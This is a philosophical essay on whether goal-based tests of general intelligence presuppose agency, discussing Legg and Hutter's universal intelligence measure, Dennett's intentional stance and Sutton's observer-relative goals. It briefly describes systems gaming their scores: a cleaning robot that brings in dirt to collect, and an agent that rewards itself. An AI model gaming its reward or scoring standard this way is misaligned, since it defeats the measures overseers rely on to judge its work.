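# Can tests for general intelligence avoid presupposing agency?

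## Agents, goals and general intelligence: the terms of the question

General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to measure it in machines. Many of the definitions they use mention goals. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) listed some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and derived one from them: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

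An agent, in most philosophical usage, is something that acts to bring about what it aims at. So a test built on this definition seems to apply only to agents, and a tester who wants to use it on a new machine seems to need to know first whether the machine is an agent. That would matter less if everything intelligent were an agent, but nobody has settled whether that is true. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the relationship between intelligence and agency "not yet well understood" and leaves open whether either requires the other.

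### A chess program, a thermostat and a text predictor

Suppose a chess program, a thermostat and a text predictor all score badly on a test. A text predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next.

Suppose a chess program loses all forty games against a club player. It may play chess poorly, or its programmer may have built it to lose, as a toy for small children. Losing on purpose can take a good deal of calculation, and in that case the low score means only that the tester counted wins while the program searched for defeats.

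The tester then tests whether the thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees, and the room stays at 15. The sensor may be faulty, or somebody may have turned the dial to 15, in which case the thermostat is working perfectly. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat could have kept the room at 20 but did not want to.

Suppose a tester types a question from a chemistry exam into a text predictor, and the program continues with question 2 and then question 3. It scores zero. But exam papers do go on to the next question, so the output is an excellent prediction of the rest of the page, and the same program might produce the right answer if the tester typed "Model answers" at the top. Whether it makes sense to ask if the program knew the chemistry but didn't try depends on whether a text predictor tries to do anything.

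### System, environment, policy and reward

A *system* is whatever the tester tests, whether or not it is an agent. Its *environment* is whatever receives its outputs and returns its inputs: the board and the opponent for the chess program, the room and the boiler for the thermostat, the person at the keyboard for the text predictor. Somebody has to choose where the system ends and the environment begins. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which an observer may or may not count as part of the person. One could likewise count the boiler as part of the thermostat.

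*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives these ideas a mathematical form. At each step the system produces an output and the environment returns an input. The history is the record of these exchanges so far. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each output for every history. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each next input, given the history and the system's latest output. The thermostat's policy can be stated in one line: if the last reading was below the setting, switch the heating on with probability 1. The text predictor's policy gives the probability of every possible next word after every possible stretch of text.

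Neither rule contains a goal. Scores enter with *reward*, a number sent to the system that scores its current situation. Orseau and colleagues use a reward function u, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history. The value of a policy in a given environment is then the total reward one should expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose the thermostat earns 1 for each minute in which the room is within a degree of 20 and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. If the room is too cold in the first minute and warm enough in the next two, those three minutes contribute 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The sum is the same even if nobody sends these numbers to the thermostat, and a tester could also calculate a value for a brick.

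### Two senses of "agent"

In much of computer science, all three of these systems already count as agents. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's best-known textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, "every program is an agent". In this thin sense, an agent is anything that maps inputs to outputs. Russell and Norvig accepted this because they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents.

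In the strong sense, an agent is something that pursues goals. Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of this sort, and required that an agent sense its environment and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because the program runs once and its output normally does not affect its next input. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an oddity at the extreme end of the definition, but its inclusion shows how much the definition depends on what counts as an agent's "own agenda".

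Abel and colleagues define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They split it into four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with its surroundings, and it adjusts what it does in light of them. A bird flapping its wings meets the second condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. They argue that an observer must make some choice before applying any of the four, such as where to draw the boundary or which changes in behaviour count as adjustment, and that whether a system qualifies as an agent can depend on that choice.

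Many philosophers define agency more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which usually means acting for reasons. The entry also allows that simpler organisms may be agents without mental representations. In the loosest sense, in which any cause acts on its effect, it describes agency as "virtually everywhere".

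Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and they compare OpenAI's with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Since "system" already covers the thin sense, "agent" can be reserved for the strong one.

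### Three senses of "goal"

OpenAI describes the tasks as the user's. A system can serve someone's goal without having that goal or any other. The word "goal" is also used for at least three different things.

A *scoring standard* is the rule by which a tester counts outputs as better or worse, whether or not the system aims to meet it. The standard can fail to capture what the tester wants. Russell and Norvig warn that "you often get what you ask for" and give the example of a cleaning robot measured by the amount of dirt it picks up. A clever one may bring in dirt every morning in order to clean it up. An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because it helps explain or predict what the system does. A *system's own goal* is one that the system has and that guides its behaviour, if there is such a thing.

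A thermostat shows how a scoring standard, an attributed goal and a system's own goal can differ. Suppose an energy company's standard for scoring the thermostat is how little gas the boiler burns. After watching it for a week, the tenant predicts it well by attributing to it the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. Inside, a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch. The thermostat's own goal may be the setting on the dial, or it may have none. If the tenant turns the dial down to 15, the score improves and the attributed goal changes, but the scoring standard stays the same.

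Goals are easy to attribute. Abel and colleagues observe that one can credit a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the temperature to 20, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits every system, whatever it does, because no output is worse than any other.

Saying that a system has a goal of its own is a stronger claim, and for some chess programs the evidence that would support it is fairly easy to describe. These programs contain a function that scores positions and a search that picks the move leading to the best-scoring one. Reversing the sign of the function makes the program play to lose without making it any worse at calculating. The text predictor has no part that is so easy to identify. Its makers trained it by rewarding accurate predictions, but the finished program may or may not contain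 anything that corresponds to that standard.

### Dennett's stances

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) examines when it is reasonable to attribute a goal to a machine, using the example of a person trying to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would use the laws of nature to trace the flow of energy through the circuits until a move came out. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for predicting breakdowns, where it is enough to see that the machine is not plugged in. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and works out from the program what the computer will do if it functions as designed. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for that. The player therefore takes the *intentional stance*, assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and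 predicts that it will make the most rational move. Such predictions fail wherever the program has a weakness, but an opponent has no better method. An engineer redesigning the same computer would take the design stance, and a repairman would take the physical stance.

An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it can be applied to anything. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of a lectern in a lecture hall, which could be described as staying put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. He replied that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing. Applying the stance to a chess computer greatly improves our ability to predict what it will do.

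Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat in between, "on the knife edge", because its mechanical description (if it is colder than the setting, heat) is about as simple as the description in terms of a goal (keep the temperature near the setting). For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the mechanical description is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal description is just that it wants to win at Go. Their formal test of agency is based on such comparisons. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a related condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Talk of goals adds something when an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single physiological explanation covers just those cases. A plain thermostat would not meet this condition, because one simple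 mechanism explains everything it does.

Philosophers disagree about what a goal is. Dennett mainly discusses beliefs, but taking the intentional stance means attributing desires as well, and the same dispute arises for both. For a realist, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether they have a particular virus, because there is an inner state that observers can guess at more or less accurately. On the rival view, it is like asking whether someone has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what one is interested in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) entry illustrates a moderate version of the rival view with the equator. There is no red stripe running through the Congo, but it is still true, and useful to know, that a country lies on the equator.

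Dennett claimed a position between the two. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone would still miss something real, because they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

The disagreement affects what a tester needs to examine. If goals are inner states, good predictions of the text predictor's behavior are only evidence that it has a goal, and the tester may have to look inside it. If goals are useful descriptions, predictive success of the right kind is enough for it to have one. The thermostat seems a weak candidate on either view. Dennett notes that the same control mechanism, attached to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the mechanism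 itself ties its supposed goal to temperature. Such substitutions become harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and affecting its surroundings.

### What "general" adds

People who call intelligence general usually mean at least that it has *breadth*. A chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else lacks breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes a definition of breadth as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". One definition in Legg and Hutter's collection equates intelligence itself with doing well at a broad range of tasks.

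Other definitions in the collection are based on *novelty*, the ability to solve new problems or handle unfamiliar situations. Breadth does not guarantee this ability, since a system that stored a correct answer for each of ten thousand tasks would have great breadth but could not do a task outside that set. The ability also comes in degrees. The chess program can handle positions that have never occurred in any game, but only in chess. Dennett's thermostat can move from rooms to water tanks only because an engineer rewires it, so the flexibility in that case is the engineer's.

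Both ideas need a scoring standard, which means somebody has to decide which tasks to include and what counts as doing well at them. Molina (2026), in *What is an Intelligent System?*, observes that combining many benchmarks into one figure involves a design decision about which tasks to choose and how to weight them, and that there is no consensus on this. Two testers could therefore agree on every result and still rank the same systems differently for generality, without either having asked whether any of the systems has a goal of its own.

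## The circularity argument and its different forms

Researchers often define general intelligence in terms of goals. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, lists five such definitions from the years 2007 to 2022. On one of them, intelligence serves to maximise an agent's reward. On another, a truly general AI has to find and refine its own goals without human help. Calderonio concludes that the ability to achieve a variety of goals "implies an underlying form of agency" in whatever has that ability. This suggests an argument against goal-based tests, with three premises and a conclusion:

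1. General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments.
2. To test a system for this ability, a tester has to say which goals the system has.
3. Only agents have goals.
4. So a tester can apply the test only to a system that the tester already takes to be an agent.

A definition or test is *viciously circular* if only someone who already knows its answer can apply it. Step 4 does not yet describe a circle. A doctor, for example, can use a blood-pressure cuff only on something with blood vessels, but the reading is still useful because the doctor isn't using the cuff to find out whether the patient has any.

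People who call goal-based tests circular may be making any of three charges. The *definitional charge* is that researchers define agency and intelligence in terms of each other. The *evidential charge* is that testers infer a system's goal only from its success, then use that goal to score the same success. The *charge of restricted scope* is that testers exclude non-agents before the test begins.

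### What premise 2 means by "goal"

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "goal" means. If it means a scoring standard, the tester does have to state a goal, because nobody can mark an exam without deciding what counts as a right answer. But premise 3 is then false, because the standard belongs to the tester, who can apply it to anything that produces outputs, including a thermostat.

If "goal" means a system's own goal, premise 3 is true, because having such goals makes something an agent in the strong sense. But premise 2 is then false, because a teacher can mark a pupil's algebra without knowing whether the pupil wanted a good grade or just wanted to go home. So one of the two premises is false on either reading, and the argument looks sound only if "goal" changes meaning between them.

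A defender can rescue the argument by defining general intelligence as the ability to achieve *one's own* goals, since the tester would then need to know what those goals are. The definition in Calderonio's list that requires an AI to find its own goals comes close to this. Legg and Hutter's wording could refer to an agent's own goals or to any goals, though their formal measure supplies the goal from outside. Definitions of agency vary in the same way. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires an agent to show perception, action and goal-directedness but accepts any goal, and notes that stronger definitions require goals that are somehow intrinsic to the agent.

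Attributing goals to a system does little to help the argument. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that an observer may describe a system as having goals even when goals do not determine what it does.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a definition of generality that needs only a scoring standard. Let M be the system, let f_M(t) be its score on a task t, from 0 to 1, and let Q give each task a probability. The generality of M is the score to expect on a task drawn at random from Q:

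E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Suppose Q picks a chemistry question half the time, and a translation and a chess problem a quarter of the time each. A text predictor that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 on these has a generality of 0.4 + 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.65. Calculating this doesn't require deciding whether the predictor wants anything. Dhar and colleagues add that the average is not enough, since one system may fail only on easy tasks and another only on hard ones, so they also look at how success falls off as tasks get harder.

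Ignoring a system's own goals makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. A program that beats a grandmaster forty times in a row can play chess, whatever its goals, but one that loses forty times may have been built to lose. A tester who assumes nothing about agency still needs some reason to think that the score reflects what the system can do.

### Agency and intelligence defined through each other

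Molina describes an agent as an entity that observes its environment and acts to achieve its goals, and reports a common view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. These definitions are not circular, because the definition of an agent does not mention intelligence, but both depend on the word "goal". *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* first describes goals as what goal-directed systems push towards, then calls this circular because researchers do not know how to formalise "goal-directed system" either. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) cites a similar complaint by Barandiaran and colleagues that many definitions of an agent "rely on additional undefined terms" such as perception, action and goal.

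Defining words in terms of each other is often harmless. A buyer is someone who buys from a seller, and a seller is someone who sells to a buyer, but anyone can learn both words by watching money and goods change hands. The circularity would be vicious if a dictionary defined an agent as a system that pursues goals intelligently, a goal as whatever an agent pursues, and intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals. Readers could not use these definitions to classify a thermostat unless they already knew which systems were agents. The charge that the definitions are circular is therefore serious only if "goal" cannot be explained without referring to agency or intelligence.

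### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's repair

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition does not mention agents. The word "computational" excludes other things that help to achieve goals, such as strong arms. McCarthy thought people, many animals and some machines had intelligence of various kinds and degrees. He also thought nobody yet had a solid definition that did not refer to human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent.

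McCarthy's definition leaves open what it is to have a goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), tried to fill this gap in *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016). He argues that having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer, even though we talk about it as a property of the system itself. He compares this relation to Dennett's stances. On his account, a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

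The thermostat therefore has a goal for a homeowner but not for a repairer. Similarly, someone who wrote a chess program may do better against it, and may beat it, by working through its procedure rather than thinking of it as trying to win, at least if the program does not look many moves ahead.

This answers the definitional charge, because a tester can find out whether a system is more usefully described by its outcomes without first deciding whether it is an agent or intelligent. But if goals depend on the observer, so does intelligence. Sutton accepts this, and in the slides for his talk *Creating Human-level AI* he places intelligence "in the eyes of the beholder, not in the thing itself".

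On Sutton's view, the result of a test can depend on how well the tester understands the system. Suppose an engineer studies a chess program until she can easily predict every move from its code. For her, the program no longer has goals, so it is no longer intelligent, although nothing in it has changed. Dennett avoids this result because he treats the success of the intentional stance as an objective matter. Sutton could avoid it by using one standard observer for every test, with a stated amount of knowledge and computing power.

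In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, Sutton (2023) also describes goals without involving an observer, as maximising a reward that the agent receives from outside. This removes the oddity, but it also means that a thermostat has no goal, because it receives no reward.

### Inferring the goal from the success

A tester can use Sutton's 2016 definition to decide when to credit a system with having goals, but not which goals to credit it with. Suppose a tester finds a thermostat in an empty house, sees that the room stays at 15 degrees, concludes that the thermostat's goal is 15 degrees and gives it full marks. If the room had stayed at 12, the tester would have concluded that the goal was 12 and given it the same marks. By this method, a rock that rolls downhill also gets full marks. The test is viciously circular because the tester has to know what the system achieves before choosing the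 standard to judge it by, so no system can fail.

Other kinds of evidence can break the circle. In an earlier essay, *Mind Is About Information* (2001), Sutton repeats an example from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water gets caught in an upturned jar and stays there. A frog in the same jar keeps trying different things until it finds a way round. The frog's failed attempts would be evidence of its goal even if it never got out. A tester who infers the goal from them can then score the frog on how long it takes to escape, and the frog may score badly. The tester could also infer the thermostat's setting from one week's readings, then score the thermostat the following week with a window open.

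The same behaviour may fit several goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who studies a physical system and asks whether its actions are consistent with trying to achieve a particular goal. If more than one goal fits, a tester could end up with two scores for the same behaviour. Looking inside the system may not settle which goal is correct. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with searching for them in a model's internal states. These problems make the inferred goal uncertain, but they do not make the test circular, and they do not arise if the tester fixes the scoring standard before the test begins.

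### Leaving non-agents out

A Bayesian reasoner is a system that revises probabilities as evidence comes in. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), a paper about when a physical system counts as an agent, says that such a reasoner is not an agent because it has no goal and no actions for achieving one. If a Bayesian reasoner diagnosed illnesses more accurately than any doctor, and did equally well with engine faults and crop diseases, someone who tests only agents would still never give it a score.

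Excluding the reasoner is not circular. The tester has to know whether the reasoner is an agent, but the test measures how intelligent it is, which is a different question. Similarly, the organisers of an amateur race have to check who is an amateur before anyone runs. But reporting that the excluded reasoner had scored zero would be a mistake.

A worse mistake would be to treat the fact that every high-scoring system was an agent as evidence that intelligence requires agency. That reasoning would be viciously circular, because the entry rule allowed only agents to take the test. People who favour the rule have to argue for it separately, as Kugele and Franklin (2020) do in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*.

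How much the rule excludes depends on what counts as having a goal. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), Sutton used the rule to exclude large language models, the text predictors behind chatbots. He said that something without goals is "just a behaving system" and not intelligent. Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Sutton replied that this is not a goal, because predicting tokens does not influence the tokens or change the world.

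Sutton's 2016 definition contains no such condition. It leaves out the words "in the world", which appear in McCarthy's definition. Under Sutton's version, the question is whether a language model is more usefully understood through its outcomes or its mechanisms, and most people who use one know very little about its mechanisms. Sutton also told Patel that models working on mathematical problems can have the goal of finding a proof, and that they are "in some way given that goal". This suggests that the same model could qualify when it takes a mathematics test but not when it predicts text.

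Calderonio's view would exclude far more. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they only executed a program that allowed for adaptation. He contrasts machines with complex organisms, which can choose whether to respond to an input. If he is right, and only agents can be generally intelligent, then no machine that needs starting could qualify, however many problems it solved, and there would be no point in testing it.

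### Forming a problem before solving it

A tester who supplies a scoring standard can avoid all three charges. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, have an objection that applies even then. They start from Legg and Hutter's definition and list what it takes as given:

- **A boundary.** There has to be a clear line between the agent and its environment, which also determines what kinds of exchange can take place between them.
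- **An environment.** It exists in advance and independently of any observer. The agent can discover how it behaves and respond, but cannot change its rules.
- **A goal.** Environments do not really hand out rewards. Some states are better than others only in relation to what the agent is after, so the agent must already have a goal that assigns values to them.
- **Prior capacities.** The agent has knowledge from past interactions and enough computing power to match its actions to what it observes. Real agents do not appear ready-made, and some evolutionary process has to produce them.

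Weinbaum and Veitas grant that all this is sensible for practical purposes, but they object that the definition leaves out processes that may themselves be intelligent, such as the gradual formation of a boundary, or an encounter in which two parties' goals take shape as they interact. They even claim that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because predicting how those agents will respond requires knowing something about their goals. This last claim goes too far, because the environment μ can respond to everything the system has done so far, so it can contain an opponent who adapts. The opponent's responses have to follow some rule, but nobody has to know what it is.

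Their argument about goals is stronger. Defining a goal means defining a problem, and they argue that general intelligence begins earlier, with "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". Suppose the shops in a town centre are closing. The cause may be a lack of parking or high rents, and much of the skill is in working out which. A system told to find space for 200 more cars has no chance to show that skill.

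Weinbaum and Veitas consider whether a "universal goal" covering all possible goals would remove the limitation, but they reject the idea as absurd because any actions that served some of these goals would harm others. For example, nobody can keep a room at 15 and 20 degrees at once. In their view, some outcomes are better than others from an agent's perspective only once it has a particular goal, which it may acquire gradually. This is a good argument against a single all-inclusive goal, but a tester can set many goals one at a time and average the results, as Dhar and colleagues do with tasks.

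A tester can also make finding the problem part of the task. For example, the tester could give a system the town's records, ask it what is going wrong in the centre, and have experienced planners grade the answer. The planners would need a scoring standard, but nobody would tell the system which problem to solve. So Weinbaum and Veitas have a strong case against tests consisting only of well-defined problems, but not against scoring standards in general. However, a scoring standard cannot easily be used to assess a system that develops an aim nobody thought of grading.

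### Intelligence as a process that produces agents

Weinbaum and Veitas propose treating intelligence as the process by which agents come into existence, and they call this *open-ended intelligence*. They take the idea of *individuation*, the formation of an individual from elements that do not yet make up a whole, from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

Weinbaum and Veitas's model begins with a population of elements that affect one another. By chance, some of them form a cluster, affecting each other more than they affect the rest. If frequent interactions become more frequent, as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, the cluster becomes more distinct and acquires a boundary. Later, the processes inside the cluster may come to depend on one another in closed loops, so that together they sustain it. Values form during this process. They compare the formation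 of values to a large market, where different buyers and sellers first agree on very different prices for the same goods, and the differences shrink as information spreads.

Weinbaum and Veitas's main example is evolution, which they think deserves the name "General Intelligence" more than anything else does. Organisms are excellent solutions to problems that nobody stated in advance and that become apparent only when someone observes how the organisms live. This approach avoids the definitional charge because it treats agents as a product of intelligence, not a condition for it. Weinbaum and Veitas do call the elements of their population "agents", but only in a sense that requires no goals or values. The disadvantage is that their concept of intelligence excludes very little. They credit stars, rivers and buildings with some intelligence, though usually a limited amount.

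They also suggest how to measure it:

Int_t(P) = F(I_t(P), OC_t(P))

Here P is the population and t is time. I is information integration, or how strongly the elements' states correlate with each other relative to their correlation with the surroundings. OC is operational complexity, or roughly how many different behaviours the population can show. Ten lamps that always flash together are highly integrated but have only two states, all on and all off, while ten that flash independently have 1,024 possible states and no integration. Weinbaum and Veitas want a measure that balances the two quantities.

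With enough data, a researcher might calculate both quantities for a brain, an ant colony or a market without deciding whether any of them is an agent. The researcher would still have to draw a boundary by choosing what counts as an element and as a state. Weinbaum and Veitas call the formula conceptual and describe F only as a balanced combination, so two researchers could rank the same populations differently from the same data. They also admit that the measure does not show whether influence runs in both directions, as their theory requires. For example, a string of fairy lights whose controller runs a hundred different patterns would have both integration and variety, although no lamp affects any other.

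A more basic difficulty is that neither quantity depends on whether the population gets anything right. To check that high values go with intelligence, a researcher would need another way to tell which populations are intelligent. The obvious way is to see what they can do, which requires a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them.

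## A measure that supplies the goal from outside: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a set of tasks that includes everything a computer could simulate. Their formula expresses their informal definition of intelligence as a single number. Each task has its own reward rule, so the tester does not have to find out the system's goals.

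### Actions, observations and rewards

The environment sends the system an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the system responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1.

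Legg and Hutter considered other ways to give a system a goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each system would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but a dog, for example, wouldn't understand. So they used rewards, as an animal trainer does. A dog that gets a biscuit whenever it rolls over may learn to roll over. In a narrow sense its goal is always to get biscuits, but the trainer can give them for almost any trick.

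The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is again its expected total reward, but somebody has to decide how much late rewards count. Suppose one system quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount factor γ would settle the matter, but only by imposing a time limit. With γ at 0.95, a system has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter therefore drop γ and require instead that no environment ever pays out more than 1 in total:

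V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

In the coin game, the prizes would have to shrink from round to round so that they add up to 1. A policy with a 50% chance of guessing right in each round would then have a value of 0.5.

### Weighting the environments

There are infinitely many environments, so a tester cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it with a loop. A typical random string of the same length has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The K of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. This length depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer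 on which the program runs.

An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. If K is 10 the weight is 1/1,024, and if K is 20 it is about one in a million. The universal intelligence of a policy, written Υ(π), is the sum of its values in all environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. If E contained only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 4, their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16. A policy with values of 0.5 and 0.8 in those environments would score 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175.

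Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score under this formula. It collects a lot of reward in chess, but chess has little weight because simulating it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines an ideal predictor with an ideal planner, gets the highest possible score. No program can calculate K in general, so Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, which a practical test could only approximate.

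Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments carry most of the weight, a system that prefers simple hypotheses will do better on average.

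*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition of universal intelligence. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or below, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

### Any policy counts as an agent

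The informal definition uses the word "agent", but the formula requires only a policy, π. Legg and Hutter say that π could be a person pressing buttons or an algorithm that generates the digits of √e. The algorithm outputs 1, 6, 4, 8, 7 and so on whatever happens around it, yet it still has a score because some environments reward those outputs. Alexander gives an even simpler example, a function that performs the same action forever, and both this function and the digit-generating algorithm are agents only in the thin sense.

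The definitional charge therefore does not apply to this measure, because a tester can calculate a thermostat's score without first knowing whether it is an agent or intelligent. The evidential charge does not apply either. The environment's rule for assigning rewards is a scoring standard fixed before the system acts, so the tester does not infer a goal from the system's success.

Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence requires more of an agent than their formula does. In *Universal Intelligence* they write that the kind of intelligence they care about comes into effect when an agent has an objective that it "actively pursues". An earlier version, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), argued that without any objective an agent's intelligence "would have no observable consequences". This is doubtful, because the Bayesian reasoner that diagnoses illnesses may have no objective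 of its own, yet anyone could check its diagnoses against what the patients turned out to have. The formula does not depend on the claim.

The formula also does not depend on how a system works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or such a table, as long as it does well in a wide range of environments.

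### What the measure still assumes

To apply the formula, a tester has to draw a boundary between system and environment, and it matters which side the reward is on. The pain of touching something hot arises inside the person, so one could argue that reward belongs to the agent. Legg and Hutter reply that this would make their framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum reward. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they treat the goal system as part of the environment. A tester can easily arrange this for a program in a laboratory. With a human subject, the tester can offer points or money, but the subject's nervous system determines how rewarding they are.

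The system also needs a channel for receiving reward. If somebody decides which of a thermostat's outputs count as which guesses, the tester can calculate its reward in the coin game, but cannot send it that reward because its only input is the temperature. With a text predictor, the tester could type a score after each answer, though the predictor might treat the number as just more text.

Even when the reward channel exists, the same reward can matter more to one system than to another. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between people and machines. In a puzzle game, an AI system's designers have probably built it to aim only for a high score, whereas people differ in how much they care about the points. A person who loses to the machine may be worse at puzzles or just less interested in the score.

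Finally, the score reflects a system's ability only if the system responds to reward by working out what earns it and then doing that. Legg and Hutter admit that under this method "solving the task, and simply learning what the task is, become confounded", and that testers therefore have to interpret the results carefully. Suppose an environment shows two numbers at a time and rewards a system for giving their product. Two systems multiply equally well, but one tries multiplication in the third round, while the other tries sums, differences and averages first and starts multiplying in round 200. The second system scores lower, although telling both to multiply might have removed the difference. Working out what a task is may well be part of intelligence, but a single score doesn't show which of the two abilities was lacking.

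### A learner that avoids reward

Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game are biased, so that each lands heads with probability 0.8. Both coins land heads in 64% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), exactly one does in 32%, and neither does in 4%. A program that counts the results will soon detect the bias and guess 2 every time, winning 64% of rounds. A program that guesses at random wins a third of them.

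Suppose another program keeps the same records and estimates the bias just as accurately, but chooses the guess least likely to win. It guesses 0 every time and wins 4% of rounds, so in this game the measure ranks it below a program that guesses at random.

A program that always guesses 0, regardless of the results, would also win only 4% of rounds. Replacing the coins with two that each land heads with probability 0.2 would distinguish the two programs. The table shows the share of rounds each program wins with each pair of coins, after any learning is complete.

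| Program | Heads with probability 0.8 | Heads with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the bias and seeks reward | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Guesses at random | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learns the bias but cycles through 0, 1, 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always guesses 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Learns the bias and avoids reward | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The rigid program does very well with the new coins. The reward-avoider switches to guessing 2 and keeps losing, which it could not do so reliably without learning the new bias.

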